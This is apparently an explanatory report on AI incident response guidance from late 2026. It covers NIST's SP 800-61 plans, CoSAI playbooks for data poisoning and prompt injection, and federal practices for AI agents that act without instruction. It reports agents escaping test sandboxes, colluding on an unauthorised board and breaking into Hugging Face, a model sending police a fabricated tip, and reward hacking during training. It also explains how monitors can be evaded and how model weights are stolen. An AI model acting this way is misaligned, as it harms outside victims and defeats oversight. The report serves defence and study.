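NIST has set no deadlines, and it doesn't seem to have released a draft of the revised SP 800-61 by early December 2026. Revision 3, the latest, took exactly a year to go from public draft (3 April 2024) to final version, according to the project's news page, NIST's *Incident Response* (2024). If a draft for AI came out in spring 2027 and took about as long, the final version would come out in spring 2028.

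### When only the attacker uses AI

A harder question for NIST's staff is who SP 800-61 is for. In his workshop slides, Nelson describes it as a guide to cybersecurity incidents for every organisation's incident response team. He then lists the roles AI can play in such an incident. It can be the target. It can help attackers or defenders deceive people, with more convincing phishing emails or better decoy systems. It can also help either side do more, by running an attack campaign on its own or by spotting intruders.

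Only the first role fits the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident that NIST shares with CISA's playbook, but the others can harm even an organisation that has never bought an AI product. Nelson therefore asks what guidance would suit SP 800-61's current readers when AI is only on the attacker's side. He also notes that revision 3 doesn't assume defenders use AI.

If a language model wrote the fake login page that fooled an accounts clerk, her employer's incident response team would respond just as it would if a person had written it. The team probably couldn't tell that a model had written the page, so an instruction that began "if the attacker used AI" would be hard to follow during an incident.

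There is still a case for mentioning attackers' AI in SP 800-61. If automated attacks arrive faster and in greater numbers, a team may need to contain more of them automatically and prioritise alerts more strictly. NIST could make these changes in rows that every organisation already uses, without a special category for attackers' AI, because a team would need them for any fast attack, with or without AI.

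Nelson says this material could also go in the Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), which has a "Thwart" focus on attacks that use AI. NIST could also publish a narrower version of the SP 800-61 profile, since Nelson and colleagues expect that some audiences, such as small businesses or federal agencies, may want their own. Either option would let a small firm without AI find guidance on phishing without having to read about protecting model weights.

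It is harder to tell which standards apply to a newer kind of incident. In 2026, AI agents being tested at several laboratories broke into other organisations' systems without being instructed to. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that none of the victims was doing either when an agent affected it. The writer co-founded the security company Mitiga, which could profit from victims' concerns, but he is right about the intended audience.

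SP 800-61 already covers much of what these victims need. The agent had no lawful authority to enter, so the break-in meets the legal definition of an incident even if no person intended it. The victim can revoke credentials and check its own logs as it would after any intrusion. Revision 3 also has a recommendation that applies to the laboratory. Under RS.MA-02.R2, an organisation should have a way for outsiders to report possible incidents. Revision 3 gives the example of a caller who claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs.

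The remaining problems are mostly late notification and lost evidence. A TechRadar article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one such breach. A victim that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have lost the relevant ones before learning of the breach, and the laboratory would hold the record of what the agent was trying to do. Keeping logs longer and requiring laboratories to notify victims would help more here than a new response life cycle.

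### A playbook for poisoned training data

Because revision 3 contains so little practical detail, other organisations have begun to supply it. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), maps AI advice to NIST's six functions and includes a small library of playbooks. For the response itself, the framework returns to the four phases of revision 2. Revision 3 allows organisations to use whichever model suits them, and a sequence of phases is easier to follow during an emergency than a table of outcomes.

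CoSAI writes its playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks that both people and software can carry out. One playbook, which has two working steps, covers poisoned training data. In CoSAI's example of poisoning, an attacker adds fake reviews to a dataset so that a model favours certain products.

1. **Scan the data.** Software runs a notebook, a file of executable code, over the training set. It looks for reviews with odd labels and for shifts in the overall pattern, such as a sudden run of praise for one brand of kettle. The sample settings treat any data point that scores above 0.85 as anomalous.
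2. **Review the results by hand.** An analyst compares the suspicious reviews with known signs of poisoning. One such sign is a backdoor signature, a trigger phrase that an attacker has planted so that the model misbehaves whenever it reads it. The analyst then decides how likely poisoning is.

The playbook ends there, whatever the analyst decides.

The second step could be slow. If 2% of the reviews score above the threshold, the analyst has 20,000 to read, which takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks, at 30 seconds each. The shop could raise the threshold to shorten the list, but then it would miss more of the fake reviews that look nearly normal, which are the kind a careful attacker writes. The threshold of 0.85 is only a starting point, because its meaning depends on how the notebook calculates the score.

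CoSAI labels this a detection playbook, so its early ending is defensible. In CACAO, one playbook can call another, so a team could add a second one for the repair. But CoSAI's own playbook template also includes severity, containment, recovery and communication, and a team that downloaded this sample expecting a full response would run out of instructions during an incident.

The framework covers most of the missing steps elsewhere. Before changing anything, the team makes forensic copies, including one of the model's weights. It then removes the poisoned data and either returns to a secure earlier version of the model or retrains from a trusted baseline. Next it tries to reproduce the attack and tests the new version's performance and fairness. Finally, it restores the service in stages, with management's approval and closer monitoring than usual.

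Between the scan and the repair, someone also has to check whether any model has already trained on the bad reviews. If none has, the shop can delete the reviews and skip the rest of the repair. CoSAI recommends keeping an inventory of datasets and models and tracking which user inputs enter training data, but the sample playbook has no step for checking either record.

The prompt injection playbook in the same library is more complete. The team first determines how the malicious text arrived. It suspends the session if a user typed the text, filters or removes the document if the model retrieved it, and takes the agent offline if the text is in its configuration. In all three cases the team alerts the security centre and logs the incident. People can use the playbook as a checklist as it is, but engineers would probably have to rewrite the file before software could run it, because the branches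 use a step type called "decision", which isn't in the framework's own list of CACAO step types.

CoSAI also adapts containment to the kind of system. Responders reset the memory of an assistant with memory, isolate the data source of a system that retrieves documents, and disable an agent's tools. CoSAI's suggestions for basic language models include lowering the temperature, which is a weaker measure because it doesn't remove a planted instruction and could make a bad answer more consistent.

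### Other guidance and its status

The Cyber AI Profile is closest in form to revision 3 of SP 800-61, since both are profiles of CSF 2.0. NIST wants it to help organisations manage the cybersecurity risks of AI and use AI in their own defence, so incident response is only part of it. A team could eventually look up the same row in both documents and find the general advice in SP 800-61 and the AI advice in the profile.

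NIST discussed a preliminary draft of the profile with outside experts in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes, including a consistent vocabulary for AI, use cases that would make the profile easier to apply, and whether it can stay stable over time. NIST is also working on control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

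In May, NIST (2026) announced that the next version of its Cyber AI Profile would cover agents and zero trust in more detail. Zero trust means checking every access request, even those from inside the network. In August, NIST's web page for the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) still listed the profile as a draft.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, are working on a narrower standard, ISO/IEC 25870, which would set out the data elements of an AI incident report so that organisations describing similar events fill in the same fields. The original proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, says the standard is needed because governments are starting to require incident reports, and the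 data won't be consistent without a common framework. Garris, a technical adviser at the research organisation MITRE, told NIST's workshop that the standard covers incidents related to harm. It could therefore support a Part B before NIST has written one.

Sources differ on how far along this standard is. Garris's slides list it as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which ISO's members vote on a nearly complete text. ISO's own listing, which is safer to rely on, puts it several stages earlier, as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft.

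A companion standard on logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is further ahead. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes a final draft with common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a shared structure for the records. A sales page, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists incident investigation and root-cause analysis among the standard's main uses. If NIST updates SP 800-92, it could use the same structure, which could let companies operating in several countries keep one set of logs.

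The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, also publishes an incident response guide for generative AI.

| Guidance | What it adds to SP 800-61 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI framework | Sample playbooks, log fields and containment steps for different kinds of AI system. Mostly about attacks, though it also lists biased output and agents that take unexpected actions. | Version 1.0, October 2025 |
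| OWASP guide | Advice for security teams on incidents in generative AI applications. | Published |
| Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) | AI priorities across CSF 2.0, including attacks that use AI. | Draft in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Common data fields for reports of harm involving AI systems. | In development in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common requirements and a data structure for AI logs. | Final draft |

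A company that wants to improve its plan today can keep revision 3 as the overall structure and take log fields and containment steps from CoSAI's playbooks, ideally after testing the playbooks on its own systems. The drafts are useful for seeing where the standards are heading, but a buyer shouldn't write them into a long contract yet, because the numbering and definitions may change.

### Whether the guidance improves a response

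The case for these documents rests mainly on expert judgement. Nelson and colleagues justify the move away from the four-phase cycle by describing how incidents have changed, without comparing teams that used the old and new models. NIST based its roadmap on presentations and an afternoon of discussion, which can show what worries practitioners but not whether a remedy works.

CoSAI includes case studies with its framework, one of them on the 2019 Capital One data breach. That case study can show which weaknesses an attacker might exploit again, but not how quickly a team with the playbooks would have responded, because the breach happened six years before the framework came out.

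Randomly assigning teams to work through the same staged incident with or without the playbook would be a fairer test of the guidance than comparing companies that adopt it with companies that don't. Adopters probably have larger security teams and would respond faster anyway, so that comparison would be misleading. The organisers could measure how long each team took to contain the problem, how much evidence it saved and whether it shut anything down unnecessarily. Staged incidents are calmer than real ones, so the exercise results would still need checking against real cases.

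Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly evaluate their incident response programmes, and CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises every quarter and drills that record response times. If NIST's community of interest runs the exercises it has planned, it could collect such figures from many organisations and find out which parts of the guidance save time.

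## The 2026 federal practices for AI agents that act without instruction

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed these break-ins themselves, and that many of their researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. Most guidance on incident response assumes an outside intruder, but these break-ins came from the developers' own software.

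On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is separate from the planned revision of SP 800-61. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA, a news site, quotes a narrower description in which CISA singles out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Developers often switch off safeguards when testing what a model can do, so the agent in the laboratory may be more dangerous than the one customers get later.

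### What counts as a control incident

An SI control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits may be unwritten, and they may define the task or ensure that people can oversee it. An event counts as an incident even if it harms nobody outside the company.

Two hypothetical cases show what "uninstructed" means. In both, a developer asks an agent to repair a payroll program in a test environment and to leave everything else alone. In the first case, the agent can't get the program to run, finds an administrator's password in a settings file, and uses it to change another team's server. In the second, the agent reads a help page where an attacker has written "use the administrator's password to change this server", and does so. The damage and the server's logs are the same in both cases.

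An agent's action is a control incident only if it is uninstructed, which the agencies define as an action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take. This excludes cases where an agent obeys a planted instruction, and the agencies treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. Obeying a planted instruction is still a cybersecurity incident, and SP 800-61 covers it.

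The repair depends on which case occurred. In the first, there is no attacker to shut out, and another agent running on the same weights may do the same thing again. In the second, the team can remove the page and look for the attacker. The team will often need the agent's prompt log to tell which case it has.

A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a company has had a near-miss if an engineer discovers that a supposedly sealed test environment has had an open internet connection all week, but no agent used it.

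Control incidents don't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation, and one that exploits a misconfigured system. The last example helps classify a difficult case that Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. Its article, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, said the break-ins happened during misconfigured evaluations. According to TechRadar, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other.

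Those models had been told to hack a target and given a false description of their environment. The break-ins probably count as control incidents, since nobody told the models to attack real companies, but the test setup was the first thing to fix. A severity score that didn't account for the setup would overstate how far the models departed from their instructions.

### Limits and monitors

The agencies sort the ten practices into five stages.

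| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls on agents. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

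Much of the first practice is ordinary security. An agent should have only the access its task requires, and it should reach the network through a monitored gateway that allows a short list of destinations. Where possible, it should run on machines the operator uses once and discards, so it can't leave anything behind for the next agent.

The controls now have to withstand more attempts to get around them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A firm might put off fixing a small flaw in an internal system until next month because few employees would look for it, but an agent that works all night on a difficult task may try everything it can reach.

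The agencies also single out any channel an agent could use to copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside server might keep running there after the developer shut down the original. A developer therefore has to protect its weights from the model itself as well as from hackers and employees.

Developers should have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them. The agencies would allow AI attackers only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems. This limit is sensible because the attacking AI might also escape.

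The second practice covers severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders' reports, and independent auditors. According to The Vanguard USA, senior leaders should let a training run start or resume only if they find the risk acceptable. The choice of auditors may be contentious, since Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research when they could hire established incident response firms. A serious investigation probably needs both, because the non-profits know more about how agents behave and the firms know more about break-ins.

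The agencies want developers to monitor four layers for signs that an agent is acting without instruction: the model's output and reasoning, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host machine and the network. Developers can also plant canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no agent has a reason to access. If someone uses the password, an agent has probably accessed something it shouldn't have.

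METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. A monitor has to read what the agent writes, so they advise developers to treat that text as a possible attack. They also advise keeping monitors and logs where agents can't alter them, and they want shutdown policies to cover a monitor that fails. If a monitor stops reporting during a run, the developer should not assume that nothing is wrong.

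### Keeping the model as evidence

Investigators of a control incident need the model as well as the disks and logs they would copy after a break-in. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want developers to preserve items including the weights, the test environment and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), to the extent the investigation requires.

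Checkpoints can show when a behaviour began. Suppose a developer has saved one every day for 32 days and the behaviour, once it appeared, never went away. Engineers can test the checkpoint from day 16, then keep halving the range and find the first day in five tests. For a behaviour as rare as the appliance retailer's wrong refunds, which appeared in one run out of 200, each test again needs about 600 runs, so all five need about 3,000. That is still less work than guessing which change to the training caused the trouble.

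The agencies also want developers to keep records of rejected actions and tool calls, which are things the agent tried to do but the controls blocked. An investigator would see forty blocked attempts before a successful one as a sign that the developer had plenty of warning, but a security team might discard the records as failed attacks.

Besides the expense of disks, storing all this data creates security and privacy risks. Every saved checkpoint is another copy of the model to guard against theft, and reasoning records from a deployed agent raise the same privacy problem as prompt logs.

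Someone then has to read the records. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case, described below. One person reading one a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, so developers will use models to search and summarise. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. Two versions of the same model may miss the same problems and accept the same weak excuse for an action.

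Using a model from another family can be awkward because the obvious candidates belong to competitors, and the transcripts may reveal an unreleased model's abilities. A developer could keep the transcripts in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines. A second opinion from a somewhat weaker model is still useful if a person checks where the two models disagree.

Investigators should also check whether similar agents were involved in the incident or had the same failure of controls. In an ordinary investigation, a team that finds malicious software on one laptop searches the others for the same file. With agents, the shared cause may be the weights, the harness or a mistake in the test setup, so there may be no file to search for. The team has to search past runs for similar actions.

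The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), a piece on a commentary site, reports that Anthropic went back through its cybersecurity evaluations, over 141,000 runs in all, and found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems in three of them. That is about one run in 47,000, so a developer that checked a sample of a thousand runs would almost certainly have found none.

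While the search goes on, the agencies recommend shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. They also advise developers to revoke any credentials the agents reached, rebuild compromised environments, and close hidden communication channels and any other route an agent could use to continue its work.

### Restarting without training the behaviour in

Before restarting agents, a developer should rebuild from verified versions of the weights, harness and tools, and fix or report any flaw that the agents exploited. It should also check that its monitors, logs and shutdown controls work. The National Law Review adds a more specific test of replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

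In this kind of replay, engineers can feed the agent's recorded steps to the new controls. Because the steps are fixed, the model's randomness doesn't affect the result, as it does when testers ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times to see whether a bad answer comes back. If the gateway now blocks step 14, it should block it every time. But the replay tests only the recorded steps, and an agent blocked at step 14 may try something else, so developers also need live tests in an environment where a failure would do no harm.

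An incident during training raises another problem that has no equivalent in ordinary incident response. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent gets a high score by breaking its limits, the next adjustment may teach it to break them again.

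Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task, and in 20 of them it leaves the test environment and copies the answer from somewhere else. The scoring software gives those 20 attempts full marks because the answers are correct. If engineers close the gap but keep those scores, they will restart training with a model that has learned that leaving the environment earns high scores. They should discard the 20 attempts and, if the training process has already used them, go back to an earlier checkpoint.

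If the engineers penalise every escape that the monitor detects, training will discourage those escapes but still reward the ones it misses. If the monitor detects 15 of the 20, for example, the other five still earn full marks. After several rounds the alerts may stop while the escapes continue, and the engineers may conclude that they have solved the problem.

To avoid both mistakes, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning recovery procedures that don't reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. This is the most original of the ten practices' recommendations and one of the hardest to check. A developer could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for testing, but if engineers keep adjusting the model until that monitor also stops raising alerts, they will gradually recreate the problem.

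### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack when a group of them left the restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, covers the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

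METR published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

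The agents' messages raise a question about the definition of a control incident, since an agent that joined at another agent's suggestion had, in a sense, received an instruction. The agencies' definition covers "one or more" agents, so it makes more sense to judge the group as a whole. The group acted without instruction if no person told any of the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The practices came out three months later, so OpenAI could not have followed them in July. They are still a useful checklist for reviewing what went wrong.

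| Practice | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Keep agents to intended channels (1) | Failed. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they shared a board. |
| Restrict network access (1) | Partly in place. The environment had restrictions, but the agents got past them. |
| Detect unexpected activity (3) | Missing or too slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its agents. |
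| Keep evidence (5) | At least partly in place. Enough records survived for METR to count messages and participants. |
| Shut down the activity (6) | Late. OpenAI moved to contain the agents a week after the attack ended. |
| Verify containment before restart (7) | Uncertain. OpenAI paused some training, but a pause alone doesn't show what it tested. |
| Notify affected parties (8) | Late. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face who was responsible until at least nine days after the attack began. |
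| Inform the public (10) | Done. OpenAI's and METR's reports came out in August. |

The worst gap was in detection. A monitor doesn't need to understand tens of thousands of messages to detect that isolated agents are sending any. If OpenAI had been able to see traffic to the board, an alert on the first message could have stopped the run before the attack. Following the agencies' advice on limiting communication between agents would have helped more here than a better investigation afterwards.

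The pause is harder to judge. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. These are substantial steps for a company racing its competitors, and they resemble the pause the agencies advise for similar agents. But the length of a pause doesn't measure safety. A developer could restart with the same fault after two weeks, or successfully replay the incident after two days.

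### The organisations that were hit

Hugging Face at least discovered its own break-in. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote the TechRadar article thinks the agencies neglected the victims. He says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. By his own count, the total is probably over 80. He gives three examples of delay.

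| Incident | Reported delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days | How long the tip went undetected |
| A breach in Australia by OpenAI's agents | 84 days | Time from the breach to OpenAI's notice |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies in May | About four months | Time until Google confirmed it |

The author attributes the first figure to Anthropic but does not attribute the other two. Johnson's article supports the broader claim that Google has admitted such break-ins, but it gives no dates. Until the laboratories or the Australian government confirm the delays, the figures are one security vendor's account. They also should not be averaged, because taking 72 days to notice an incident is a different problem from knowing about one and not disclosing it.

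The author says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If his figures are right, an organisation notified after 84 days would have six days to save the records of the first intrusion, and one notified after four months would have lost them about a month earlier. The false police tip is worse in another way, because a police department has no reason to check its logs for a break-in and officers could act on the tip long before anyone told them that a model had invented it.

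Under practice 8, a developer should notify the parties whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, such as a hosting company whose server an agent used to reach another system. The developer should also give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts, which could fill gaps in a victim's own logs. The National Law Review's detailed summary gives no number of days for the notice, and because the practice is voluntary, a victim can't insist on notice.

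The TechRadar article also objects that the agencies' four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent reaches other companies' software. The objection is partly fair. Practice 1 limits agents' access and practice 6 covers credentials, but the developer is to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control". If an agent has taken a token that Hugging Face issued, Hugging Face has to cancel it, and can't until it knows which token the agent took.

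His advice to victims is less convincing in places. He suggests putting notification terms into contracts with every vendor of agents, which would help a company whose own assistant went wrong. It wouldn't have helped most of the summer's victims, because they weren't using the agents that attacked them and may have had no contract with the laboratory. His advice to keep logs longer and make it easy for a laboratory to reach the right person is more useful to them. Under practice 2, victims can contact the developer through its inbound channel, but only once they have some idea whose agent it was.

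### A possible test of reasonable care

A victim that sued a laboratory for negligence would have to show that the laboratory had failed to take reasonable care. Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to a task force of NIST's AI Consortium, expects the ten practices to become the benchmark for reasonable care. She writes in the National Law Review that the new definitions will also shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the documents that each side can demand in a lawsuit.

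Other lawyers have reached similar views for different reasons. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* focuses on foreseeability. A company has a weaker excuse for failing to prevent something that everyone now knows can happen, and after the summer of 2026 few developers could claim that an escape from a test environment was unimaginable. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, which discusses a different NIST draft, notes that procurement rules made SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls, binding on some federal contractors.

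Neither argument settles what a court would decide. The practices are new, and the agencies expect the technical details to keep changing and say the document isn't legal guidance. A laboratory could reasonably object if a judge measured its conduct in July against advice published in October. That defence would work better for training-safe recovery than for limiting an agent's network access, which was good security practice long before AI agents were in use.

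Law firms are already advising clients without waiting for a ruling. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a client alert published twelve days after the practices, recommends preserving AI-related evidence and testing plans for containment and recovery. Green also advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings may stay confidential in court. This could conflict with practice 8, because a laboratory that gives a victim its transcripts helps the victim clean up but may also provide evidence for a lawsuit.

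## How model weights can be stolen

To steal a model, a thief has to gain access to a machine that can read its weights and then transfer a very large file out before anyone stops it. Developers keep many copies of the weights in different places, which makes such a machine easier to reach.

### Where the weights are

The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists five environments in which a developer has to protect its weights. The table describes a typical arrangement in each.

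| Environment | Where the weights are | Who or what can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of thousands of chips, and in checkpoints on shared storage | The training software, the cluster's administrators, and staff whose programs can open the checkpoints |
| Research and testing | In copies that staff load to study the model or train it further | Research code, and often many of the researchers |
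| Internal use | On servers that answer employees' questions | The serving software and its administrators |
| Public service | On many servers, often in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies | The serving software, its administrators and possibly the cloud company's staff |
| On-premises | On hardware that another organisation runs | That organisation's administrators, unless special hardware prevents it |

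Customers and most employees get only the model's answers, so they never need to open the file containing its weights. But researchers who want to train the model further have to load the weights. They usually do this in a hurry, with experimental code, and may leave another checkpoint behind.

Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals the disk. But a chip normally needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server running it can usually read them.

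### The ways in

The simplest way to steal model weights is to sign in as someone with permission to read them. An attacker can trick a researcher into approving a login, find a storage key that an engineer left in code, or start with a junior account and gradually expand its permissions. In the logs, this access looks routine because researchers often open checkpoints.

An attacker without a useful account can look for a software flaw, often an old one with a fix that nobody has installed. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the vendor doesn't know about it yet. AI developers also depend on young, fast-changing software to train and serve models, and some model file formats allow hidden code to run when someone opens the file. If a chatbot runs code for its users, a user may find a way to make that code reach the server it runs on. A careless setting, such as one that lets anyone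 on the internet open a storage folder, can be enough on its own.

Attackers can also reach the weights indirectly, through the developer's suppliers. A training program may load hundreds of open-source packages written by strangers. An attacker who takes over one package author's account can publish an update containing code that sends out any access keys it finds. The next training job runs that code with its own permissions, which include reading the weights. Even a supplier that never handles the weights may have information that helps an attacker, such as how the developer names its servers.

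Insiders already have access, so a criminal or a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee or, given time, get its own candidate hired. An employee leaving for a rival is more likely to take methods than weights, because the rival would struggle to explain where a finished model came from and nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer over files about AI chips and data-centre software.

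Someone who gets into a data centre can remove a drive or plug in a device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the machine it is plugged into. The most extreme attacks RAND lists are armed break-ins and military takeovers. A developer that builds a data centre abroad has to consider whether the host government might one day seize it, even if such attacks sound far-fetched for an office in San Francisco.

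Finally, weights can be stolen from a partner that holds a copy, such as a cloud company, a large customer or a government agency. All of the same routes apply, and the developer may have little say over the partner's security. The developer's own government can also be a threat. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

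A thief who has gained access to a model's weights still has to copy them out. An insider with a fast drive could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes, at a gigabyte per second. Sending it over the network at 100 megabits per second would take 22 hours, and the traffic might set off an alarm. At an inconspicuous one megabit per second, it would take 93 days. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse model could first compress the file to a quarter of its size, which would cut that to 23 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression weakens the protection that a model's size provides.

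### RAND's five attackers

Much of the current vocabulary for describing weight theft comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024). The study lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, including two ways to copy a model using its answers. It also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources available to a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
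|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal group, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Leading state-backed group |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

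RAND's OC3 category includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs, although a researcher has far less money and skill than a gang and much better access. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same, but the defences only partly overlap. A company that says it can withstand OC3 attackers should therefore state whether it has tested itself against both.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It also searched for real attacks that had used each route, whether or not the target was an AI developer. RAND could still list a route with no public example if several experts said there were secret ones, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely.

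The experts then helped to score how likely each class was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a known flaw in outdated software | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
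| Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with machine-learning suppliers or packages | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score of 5 for social engineering means an 80% chance that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, not an 80% chance that the weights are stolen. The score assumes the victim is an average technology company with basic security. If a theft needs three steps and each has a 70% chance of success, all three succeed only 34% of the time.

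Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. A route with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. RAND says the most capable countries can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a developer may have to withstand many of them.

The scores are also rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about what states can do. Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one state class, though RAND's text says eight. RAND calls these routes "likely infeasible" for the weaker classes, which is too strong because a score of 1 allows a 20% chance.

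The scores in RAND's 2024 study are due for revision. RAND marked seven routes, including social engineering, as likely to change quickly, and AI agents have since become good enough at hacking to break into Hugging Face. An attacker with $10,000 can probably do more now than in 2024. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind the models, which the 2024 study left out.

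All five classes are also limited to human attackers. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover another possibility, that an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside server.

### What has leaked so far

The best-known leak of model weights began with an authorised release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

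RAND cites a second, more arguable case from January 2024, when the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems, because Meta and Mistral had already given their weights to outsiders.

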